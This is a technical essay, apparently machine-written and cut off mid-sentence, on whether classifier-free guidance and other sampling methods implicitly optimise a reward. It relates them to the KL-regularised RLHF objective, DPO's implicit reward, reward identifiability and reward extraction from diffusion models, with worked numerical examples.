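# Whether Guidance and Sampling Methods in Generative Models Implicitly Optimise a Reward

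## Guidance, rewards and what the claim means

A generative model is a computer program that represents a probability distribution over images, texts or other objects and draws new examples from it. Training fits the distribution to a large collection of existing examples. Users rarely sample from this fitted distribution directly. Instead, they make an image model follow the prompt more closely (guidance), make a language model choose its most likely words more often (a lower temperature), subtract one model's predictions from another's, or draw several answers and keep the best. These procedures change which outputs appear and how often, without altering the trained network.

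Machine learning researchers have repeatedly suggested that guidance and sampling methods implicitly optimise a reward, meaning that they raise a numerical score for outputs even though nobody wrote that score down. If this is right, it connects these methods, which take relatively little compute, with reinforcement learning, in which developers use much more compute to train a model to earn a reward they have chosen. Whether it is right depends on the method and on what "optimise" means, because under one loose reading every procedure optimises some reward.

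### How the models generate

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, a program takes a real image x and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each pixel value):

xₜ = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

As the noise level t rises, a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy image xₜ by reducing the squared error of its predictions. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that a network that predicts the noise has in effect learned the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy sample with respect to that sample. The score gives the direction in pixel space in which a small change would raise the probability of the noisy image fastest.

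Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise, and at each step it rescales the current image, adds a multiple of the score and usually adds a little fresh noise. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give the standard result that, with exact scores and infinitely fine steps, the images at every stage have the same distribution as real images with the same amount of noise added, so the final images have the same distribution as the data. Real samplers come close with a finite number of steps, and Ho and Salimans used between 128 and 1,024 for their larger images.

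A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt c and the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text y is therefore a product:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) · p(y₂ | c, y₁) · p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) · …

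These models are called autoregressive. They give the probability of a finished text directly, whereas a diffusion model gives a score at each noise level.

The letter c stands for whatever the user specifies, such as a class label ("malamute") or a written prompt. The conditional model p(x | c) is the distribution of outputs given c, and the unconditional model p(x) is the distribution without it. One network can serve as both. Ho and Salimans trained such a network by randomly replacing the label with an empty token in 10, 20 or 50 per cent of training examples. The two lower rates worked about equally well and 50 per cent did worse, so the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

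### Classifier-free guidance

Sampling from the conditional model alone often gives disappointing images, for reasons that Jiao and colleagues describe as not yet fully understood. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) is the usual remedy. At each denoising step the sampler computes the score twice, with and without the condition, and exaggerates the difference:

guided score = s(xₜ | c) + w · [s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)]

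Here s(xₜ | c) is the conditional score, s(xₜ) is the unconditional score and w is the guidance strength. Setting w = 0 gives the conditional model without guidance. A positive w moves the sample further towards what the condition makes more likely, and away from what is likely regardless of the condition.

Many papers, such as *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), instead start from the unconditional prediction and add a multiple of the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. That multiplier is usually greater than 1 and equals 1 + w, so "a guidance scale of 1" in such papers means no guidance.

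The effect is large. Ho and Salimans tested values of w from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They measured the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises the generated images with confidence and the images cover many classes. They also measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. For their 64-by-64-pixel model with the 10 per cent rate, the Inception score rose from 53.7 without guidance to 260.2 at w = 4. The FID improved slightly, from 1.80 to 1.55, at w = 0.1 and then worsened to 26.22 at w = 4. Optimising a narrow target tends to produce a similar pattern, with one measure rising steadily as the strength increases while another gets worse.

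The same formula applies to language models, with logits in place of scores and an empty or deliberately bad prompt in place of the missing condition. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this version and states that CFG is not widely used for text generation with large language models.

The obvious candidate for a hidden reward in CFG is the log-likelihood ratio, log p(x | c) − log p(x). With exact scores, the bracketed term in the formula is the gradient of this ratio for the noisy sample. But Ho and Salimans warn that real scores come from unconstrained neural networks, and the difference between two such outputs need not be the gradient of any function. Individual steps may therefore not follow the gradient of any reward.

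### The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback

To judge whether a sampler optimises a reward, we need to compare it with a method that everybody agrees uses one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the natural choice. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward r(x).

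Maximising the average reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best distribution under that objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nothing in the objective favours variety.

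Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the model they started with. The price is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

which averages, over outputs drawn from q, the logarithm of how much likelier q makes them than p does. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. The full objective for a distribution q is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

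where E_q denotes the average over outputs drawn from q, p is the reference model (in RLHF, normally the model before reinforcement learning) and β > 0 sets the price. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for training on verifiable rewards, such as a check that an answer is correct. It adds that many practical algorithms optimise only approximations of it.

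The best q has a closed form, and finding it takes a few lines. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one sum:

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

Let Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β), and define

q⋆(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting Z·q⋆(x) for the denominator gives

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q⋆)

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes exactly when q = q⋆. The unique optimum is therefore the tilted distribution, which is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way for finitely many outcomes, and shows that the loss from using any other q is β·KL(q‖q⋆). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, extends the proof to infinitely many outcomes, provided Z is finite. He traces the same formula through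 statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

For example, suppose the prompt is "dog" and the reference model produces only three pictures: a dog half hidden behind a sofa (probability 0.50), a dog in a park (0.25) and a close-up of a dog's face (0.25). Let the rewards be 0, 0.69 and 1.39, the natural logarithms of 1, 2 and 4, and let β = 1. The tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2 and 4 to give 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00, which renormalise to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The average reward rises from 0.52 to 0.87. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.17 gives an objective of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for the unchanged model. Always producing the close-up would raise the average reward to 1.39, but the KL penalty would also be 1.39, so the objective would be zero. A smaller β reduces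 the penalty for departing from the reference model and moves more of the probability to the close-up.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One method is fine-tuning, and another is changing the generation procedure, most simply by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a sampler that involves no training could reach the same distribution as reinforcement learning.

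### Three claims under one name

Papers that link sampling to rewards defend at least three different statements, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The distribution claim is that a sampler's outputs follow the tilted distribution defined by a stated reward, reference model and β. It is the most demanding of the three claims because it specifies the probability of every output. It would be false if even one pair of outputs occurred in a different ratio than under the tilted distribution.

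The improvement claim is only that a stated quantity has a higher expected value with the procedure than without it. Jiao and colleagues prove a claim of this kind for CFG, although they call it an open question what distribution CFG samples from. They show that, in an idealised continuous-time process, guidance lowers the expected value of 1/p(c | x), the reciprocal of the probability that a classifier would give to the intended label. One model and prompt for which the expected value moved the wrong way would refute a general improvement claim.

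The distribution claim implies the improvement claim for its own reward. Since q⋆ does at least as well on the objective as p does, and p pays no KL cost,

E_q⋆[r] ≥ E_p[r] + β · KL(q⋆‖p)

and the average reward must go up unless the tilt changes nothing. The converse fails, because countless distributions raise an average without being tilts. Nor does a higher average mean better outputs. In the preference experiments of *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, guidance generally produced the highest reward values for every model tested and also the worst image fidelity. At high strengths the pictures turned very bright and white, and the paper's guess is that the reward models happened to like this. Pushing a proxy reward so far that the quality it stood for gets worse is known as over-optimisation.

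Under the objective claim, the guided score or guided logits are what a network would learn if it minimised a known training loss. The ordinary conditional score, for instance, minimises the squared error of noise prediction, and someone might show that the guided score minimises a different loss that contrasts good examples with bad ones. Finding another score, or another set of logits, with a lower value of the stated loss would refute the claim. The loss must be a known one because any function minimises the squared distance to itself. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle the question for a diffusion model's outputs, because the model turns scores into images over many steps, and the guided scores at those steps need not belong to one common distribution.

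### A reward for every sampler

The distribution claim looks strict, but it has a loophole. Take any distribution q that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference model p, and define

r(x) = β log [q(x)/p(x)]

With r = β log(q/p), exp(r/β) is q/p. Multiplying by p gives q, which is already normalised, so Z = 1 and the tilted distribution is q. Every sampler that neither drops outputs nor adds new ones therefore exactly optimises some reward with a KL penalty, whatever it was designed to do.

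Suppose a faulty sampler in the dog example returns the half-hidden dog 80 per cent of the time and each of the other pictures 10 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the recipe assigns rewards of 0.47, −0.92 and −0.92, which makes the faulty sampler the perfect optimiser of a reward that favours the half-hidden dog. The sampler also satisfies the improvement claim, since the average of this reward rises from −0.22 under the reference model to 0.19. A reward fitted in this way never has a lower average under q than under p, because its average under q is β·KL(q‖p), which cannot be negative, and its average under p is −β·KL(p‖q), which cannot be positive.

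Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same identity to show that every reward has an equivalent of the form β log(π/p), where π is some language model. Equivalent rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which leaves the optimal model unchanged. A developer can therefore fit π to human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Because this form excludes no reward, it is useful for training but worthless as an explanation of a sampler. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also constructs a reward from a chosen target. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model underweights and negative for those it overweights, so tilting the reference model by this reward produces exactly the target. The paper openly starts from the target and uses the reward to study training.

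The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that moves between states, chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities, and receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. They prove that any such behaviour is optimal for a whole family of rewards, with one free number for each state, as long as every action has positive probability. For a single choice with no future, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, times the weight of the bonus, plus a constant. This is the fitted reward above with a uniform reference model. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the same characterisation and use a least-squares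 rule to pick one reward from the family, but they stress that this does not remove the ambiguity.

Korbak and colleagues make a related complaint about RLHF itself. One can rewrite its objective as plain expected reward by moving the KL penalty inside the reward, but they regard the result as a redescription that happens to be correct for that one choice of reward and gives no reason for choosing it.

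### What gives the claim content

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing the same agent under two different discount rates (how heavily it weighs the future), or in sufficiently different environments, can identify its reward up to a constant. Knowing the reward is useful when it predicts what the agent will do under changed conditions. Nearly all sampling methods have a strength setting, and turning it up is a comparable change in conditions.

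Two requirements follow for the distribution claim. Whoever makes it must fix the reward without looking at the sampler's outputs, and the same reward must go on working as the strength changes. Dymetman's derivation contains the needed test. If q₁ and q₂ are tilts of one reference model by one reward, with coefficients β₁ and β₂, then

log [q₁(x)/q₂(x)] = (1/β₁ − 1/β₂) · r(x) + constant

Changing the strength may stretch or shrink the differences in reward between outputs, but it may not alter their proportions.

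In the example of the three dogs, two samplers agree at strength 1. The first is a true tilt, with β equal to one divided by the strength, and the second drifts away from that tilt as the strength moves away from 1.

| | Half hidden | In a park | Close-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both samplers, strength 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Tilting sampler, strength 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
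| Drifting sampler, strength 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At strength 1, the original rewards of 0, 0.69 and 1.39 account for both samplers. At strength 2, they still account for the tilting sampler, but with β = 1/2 and the half-hidden dog again at zero, the drifting sampler would need rewards of 0, 1.04 and 1.15. No other choice of β makes the original rewards fit. They put the close-up twice as far above the half-hidden dog as the park picture, while the new ones put it only 1.1 times as far, and β can only multiply both distances by the same factor. The drifting sampler is therefore not a tilt by the original reward, but it is still an improver, because it raises the average of that reward to 0.97, from 0.87 at strength 1 and 0.52 in the reference model. The example needs three pictures because two would give only one distance, and some choice of β could then account for any shift towards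 the picture with the higher reward.

The claim must also specify the reference model. Ho and Salimans note that raising p(c | x) to the power w and multiplying by the conditional model gives the same distribution, after renormalising, as raising it to the power 1 + w and multiplying by the unconditional model. The same target is therefore a tilt with β = 1/w if the reference is the conditional model, or β = 1/(1 + w) if it is the unconditional model. Once the reference is chosen, CFG meets the requirement that the reward be fixed in advance, because the log-likelihood ratio depends only on the two models and not on w. The distribution claim about CFG is therefore falsifiable, and for guided diffusion it is generally false.

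## Recovering a reward from two likelihoods

Bayes' rule shows what the log-likelihood ratio rewards. It relates the two generative models used in CFG to p(c | x), the probability that an output x carries the label c:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the share of all training examples that carry the label. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = log p(c | x) − log p(c)

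The left side needs two generators, while the right side is the log-probability that an ideal classifier would give to the label, adjusted for how common the label is. Since log p(c) does not depend on x, it disappears when we take the gradient with respect to x:

s(x | c) − s(x) = ∇ log p(c | x)

The same steps work at every noise level, with the noisy image xₜ in place of x. With exact scores, the term that CFG multiplies by w therefore points in the direction that most quickly makes the noisy image recognisable as c. Ho and Salimans call the ratio an implicit classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) earlier trained a real classifier on noisy images and added its gradient to the score.

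The log-ratio measures how strongly x indicates the label c. It is positive if seeing x makes c more probable, zero if x is uninformative, and negative if x makes c less probable. It cannot exceed −log p(c), because p(c | x) cannot exceed 1, so once an image is unmistakably a malamute, improving its quality does not increase the log-ratio further.

Neither quality nor human approval appears in the formula. Suppose that half the images in a collection have the label "malamute" and half "husky", and that only three pictures are possible:

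| | Ordinary dog in snow | Blue-eyed dog in snow | Five-legged dog with malamute markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(x \| malamute) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| p(x \| husky) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| p(x) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| p(malamute \| x) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.18 | −1.10 | 0.69 |

The five-legged dog is a drawing error that the malamute model makes one time in fifty. It never occurs under "husky", so it has the highest possible reward, log 2 = 0.69. The ordinary dog has a reward of only 0.18 because many huskies look like it. Tilting the malamute model by this reward with w = 4 would raise the share of five-legged dogs from 2 to 15 per cent. In real collections, clear pictures are often easy to classify, so the ratio and quality may agree much of the time, but the derivation does not guarantee this.

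The implicit classifier may also be a poor classifier. Ho and Salimans cite a finding by Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) that classifiers trained directly to classify generally outperform those derived from generative models by Bayes' rule, even when the form of the generative model matches the data exactly. When it does not match, as with real images, there are no guarantees on the derived classifier's performance.

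### The reward in a preference-trained model

Rafailov and colleagues arrive at a ratio from the other direction. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward. If π is the optimal model, p_ref the reference model and Z(c) the normalising constant for a prompt c, the result is

r(c, x) = β log [π(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

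Computing Z(c) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical for text. DPO avoids the sum by using only comparisons. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer x⁺ to answer x⁻ with probability σ(r(c, x⁺) − r(c, x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so the two copies of β log Z(c) cancel. The loss for one labelled pair is

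−log σ( β log [π(x⁺ | c)/p_ref(x⁺ | c)] − β log [π(x⁻ | c)/p_ref(x⁻ | c)] )

Each training step raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the current ratio is higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

Because of this cancellation, DPO does not learn how good the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another. By convention, it uses the reward for which Z(c) = 1. As a result, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own answers is never above zero, however good or bad they are. If an answer about arithmetic and an answer about law both have a reward of 0.5, that does not mean they are equally good. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify the true reward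 only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, however large the sample.

Multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal model as dividing β by that constant, so two rewards can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different models. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, while a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the reward comes from how often people disagree about the same pair, which rankings alone don't record.

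### The two ratios compared

| | CFG's ratio | DPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | log p(x \| c) − log p(x) | β log π(x \| c) − β log p_ref(x \| c) |
| Difference between the models | Whether the model receives c | Training on human preferences |
| Meaning of a high value | x points strongly to c | Training made x more likely as an answer to c |
| Upper limit | −log p(c) | No fixed limit |
| Missing information | Quality and approval | Comparisons between prompts |

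In both cases the first model is exactly the second tilted by the reward. Sampling from a DPO-trained model therefore already optimises DPO's implicit reward, with the original model as the reference. Likewise, sampling from the conditional model without guidance already optimises the log-likelihood ratio, with the unconditional model as the reference and β = 1. Guidance with a positive w is meant to increase this reward beyond what the conditional model achieves at β = 1.

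The ratio of a conditional model to the unconditional model can be converted into the probability of a label because the unconditional model is an average of the conditional models for all labels, weighted by how common each label is. This Bayesian reading does not carry over to a tuned model and its base, because the base is not an average that includes the tuned model. We can invent a label, "good", and set its probability proportional to π/p_ref, provided that the ratio has a maximum, but that label means only "favoured by the tuning".

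The behaviour that tuning favours depends on the data. If annotators preferred longer answers, length will earn a reward, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a recurring problem for both RLHF and DPO. When they penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. CFG's ratio does not depend on annotators' preferences, although it does reflect any peculiarities in the labels. Using images of the wrong class as the rejected examples in DPO would make the two rewards more similar.

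### When DPO and reward-based training agree

DPO's loss is lowest at the same model that optimises the RLHF objective if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in practice by training a small language model to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs. DPO achieved a higher reward at every level of KL than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO used the true reward. Two perfect optimisers of the same objective would have produced the same curve, so the gap reflects how well the algorithms optimise in practice.

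Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the theoretical equivalence is itself conditional. Let δ be the logarithm of how many times likelier a model makes the preferred answer than the rejected one, and let Δr be the true difference in reward. The tilted distribution gives

δ_optimal = δ_reference + Δr/β

Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, so δ_reference = −3.0. With Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the optimal value is −3.0 + 2.0 = −1.0. The optimal RLHF model still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times as often as the preferred one, because the KL penalty outweighs the small reward difference.

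Yang and colleagues prove that the optimal model favours the preferred answer in every pair only if δ_reference > −Δr/β for every pair. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds. They say that when it fails, RLHF balances reward against KL, while DPO only maximises the improvement over the reference model. In the example, any δ between −3 and 0 improves on the reference model and lowers the DPO loss, but the model still favours the answer that people rejected.

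The danger is real, but it separates the two methods less sharply than the theorem suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected answer in these cases. Z(c) cancels whatever the sign of δ_optimal. With Δr = 0.2, people choose the preferred answer 55 per cent of the time. Given enough comparisons of this pair, DPO's loss is lowest where σ(β(δ − δ_reference)) = 0.55. This again gives δ = −1.0, so the two methods produce the same model, which wrongly favours the rejected answer.

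They are more likely to differ when each pair of answers has been judged only once. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and others (2024), who showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

They also argue that training can stall before the model changes its preference, because a pair has less influence as δ rises. The size of this effect depends on where δ starts. The weight on a pair begins at 0.5, and in the example it is still 0.43 when δ reaches zero. If a long answer started at δ = −30, the weight would have fallen to 0.05 by then. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which explicitly requires the model to favour the preferred answer.

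A likelihood ratio used as a reward can rank two answers correctly even when the model that supplies it usually produces the worse one. At δ = −1.0, the implicit reward correctly favours the preferred answer, by 0.2.

### Computing the ratio

Language models make the calculation easy. The probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio is a sum:

log [π(x | c)/p_ref(x | c)] = Σ log [π(xₖ | c, x₁…xₖ₋₁) / p_ref(xₖ | c, x₁…xₖ₋₁)]

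If a tuned model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the log ratio is log 1.25 + log 2 + log 1 = 0.92. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through each model. Longer answers add more terms to the sum, so the reward can depend on length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DICE, which adds a length penalty to the implicit reward for this reason.

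Diffusion models do not provide a product of this kind. Ho and Salimans explain that the noise-prediction loss, averaged evenly over the logarithm λ of the signal-to-noise ratio, is proportional to a bound on the log-likelihood, apart from terms for the two ends of the process. Those terms are the same with and without the prompt, so they cancel in the difference. The usual estimate is therefore

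log p(x | c) − log p(x) ≈ ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, c)‖² ] dλ

where ε is the noise added to the image and ε̂ is the network's prediction of it. In practice, a program adds noise to a finished image, runs the network with and without the prompt, and records how much the prompt reduces the squared error. It averages the result over many noise levels and many random draws.

Each of the two averages gives a lower bound on a log-likelihood, but the difference between these bounds does not bound the difference between the log-likelihoods. If the unconditional bound is looser than the conditional one, the estimated reward will be too high. The error would vanish with exact scores, but trained networks only approximate them.

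### Scores without a reward

Exact scores would also guarantee that the score difference is the gradient of a reward, but Ho and Salimans warn that learned scores do not. For example, suppose images have only two pixels, with values u and v, and the score difference at each point is (−v, u). If this were the gradient of a reward, the gains and losses around any closed loop would cancel, because the loop ends at the image where it began. But these vectors circulate around the origin, and moving once anticlockwise around the circle of radius 1 centred there yields a gain of 2π, so no reward has this gradient. An unconstrained network may learn a score difference with some circulation of this kind.

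The two ways of obtaining a reward from diffusion models can then disagree. The squared-error estimate gives each image a single number, but the gradient of that number need not match the score difference that the sampler follows. The sum of score differences along a path from one image to another may depend on the path.

### Extracting a reward from two diffusion models

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, deal with this problem by looking for the closest reward. They compare a base model with an "expert" model that produces better behaviour, and prove that the only correction that turns the base model's entire denoising process into the expert's is the difference between the two. With exact scores, this difference is the gradient of a "relative reward", which is unique at each noise level apart from an added constant. With learned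 scores, they use the gradient field with the smallest total squared distance from the difference.

To find it, they train a separate network ρ that takes a noisy sample and returns one number. The training loss is

‖∇ρ(xₜ, t) − [s_expert(xₜ) − s_base(xₜ)]‖²

averaged over noisy samples and noise levels. The procedure needs only the outputs of the two models, without any simulator or reinforcement learning.

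Any two distributions with the same possible outputs define a log-likelihood ratio, so extracting a reward this way is not evidence that the expert was optimising one. The experiments are informative when they compare the reward with something known independently. In the clearest case, diffusion models planned routes for a ball through four mazes. The base models learned from routes between random points, while each of 32 expert models learned from routes to one fixed goal. The extracted reward peaked at the true goal in 78 per cent of cases. A simple classifier using only this reward distinguished expert routes from base routes with an average accuracy of 84 per cent, ranging from 65 to 97 per cent.

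A second experiment used the reward to steer simulated robots whose task was to run forward as fast as possible. The average score over three robots rose from 27.8 for the unsteered base models to 32.4, while a network trained to distinguish expert from base behaviour scored 27.8. Nuti and colleagues then steered better models that had played no part in the extraction. The average rose from 71.4 to 78.8, against 75.7 with the distinguishing network. This transfer to new models is stronger evidence than success on the original pair, although the distinguishing network did slightly better on one of the three robots.

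The third experiment is the most relevant to guidance. The base was Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and the expert was Safe Stable Diffusion, which has the same weights but a different sampler that also steers away from undesirable prompts. Nuti and colleagues therefore extracted a reward from a change of guidance alone. The reward separated the two samplers' images with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but this shows only that the two sets of images differ. To link the reward to safety, the researchers inspected examples and found that the images with the highest rewards looked safe, while those with the lowest typically looked disturbing. They did not collect systematic human ratings.

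### How well DPO's implicit reward generalises

Language models allow a more direct test, because datasets of human preferences contain pairs of answers whose correct order is known. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with one added output that is trained to score answers.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset and tested on held-out pairs from it and on pairs from five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments on the held-out pairs and in more than 90 per cent on the other datasets. The differences were modest, however, with the implicit model's accuracy dropping by 3 per cent on average and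 7 per cent at most.

Small differences in ranking can still matter for training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained model that won 10.1 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4. They sampled new answers, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick winners and losers, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward and 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

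In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They gave both kinds of reward model the same data, loss function and initial language model, so that only the formula for the reward differed. In one test, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the accuracy of the implicit models fell to 0.02, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Training had taught the implicit models to reward particular words and penalise other ways of expressing the same view.

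Razin and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens. At each point in an answer, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for alternatives such as "certainly". In a simplified setting with one-token answers and frozen representations, they prove that an implicit reward ranks unseen answers no better than chance, however long training lasts.

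Larger experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a less one-sided result. The figures are average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
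| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed, but it outperformed the explicit reward when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. This does not necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues, who tested chat, instructions and summaries and left code and reasoning for later work. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward sometimes generalises better.

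They also rule out the popular explanation that an implicit reward model struggles because it must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit ones, but never generated a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the tuned model's likelihood to the original model's. To separate right from wrong answers by a reward margin of m, the tuned model need not make the right answers more than exp(m/β) times as likely as before, and a tiny probability multiplied by that constant may still be tiny.

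All of these results concern ratios trained on preferences in fairly small language models, and neither paper tested CFG's ratio. But for language models, CFG's ratio is also a sum over exact tokens, so it may not give paraphrases similar rewards.

### Rewards from one model's logits

Several recent papers dispense with the second model and read a reward from a single language model's logits. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. If f(s, a) is the logit, let V(s) = log Σ exp f(s, a), where the sum runs over all tokens. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives the reward for one token as

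r(s, a) = f(s, a) − γ·V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding the token and γ is a discount on the future. The formula treats the logit as the total value of choosing a token and subtracts the value of what follows.

With γ = 1, adding up the rewards over a whole answer gives a simple result. Each logit equals log p(a | s) + V(s), so every V except the first and last cancels. If the value of a finished text is zero, the total is

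log p(x | c) + V(c)

This is the log-likelihood of the answer plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It amounts to a log-likelihood ratio in which the second model gives every token sequence the same weight.

*LC-ERD* describes the recovered reward as unique, but it is unique only because the paper chooses the reward with the smallest norm. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position in a text changes the rewards of individual tokens but not the model's probabilities, so many rewards fit the same model. The choice among them is a convention, as it was in the earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning.

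The likelihood may also be a poor reward. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the proof that logits contain a general reward assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal expert demonstrations. Internet text does not meet this assumption. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model of human writing should represent it, but a reward based on likelihood might score it as highly as the truth.

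The assumption is more plausible for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on selected good answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this training is equivalent to a known method of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper then recovers a reward for each token by comparing the tuned model with a baseline, and uses that reward for further training. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, similarly treat supervised fine-tuning as a special case of the implicit reward learning in DPO. They add that the KL term stops constraining the model during ordinary fine-tuning, and report relative gains of up to 25 per cent from lowering the learning rate.

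Even with well-chosen training data, a single model's likelihood favours obvious text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias in open-ended writing. Its correction again bases the reward on two likelihoods, comparing a specialist model, tuned on good examples of the relevant kind of text, with a generalist one. A phrase that is likely under both models then receives little reward.

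## Whether guided sampling maximises the implicit reward

According to the distribution claim for CFG, with the conditional model as the reference and β = 1/w, guided samples follow

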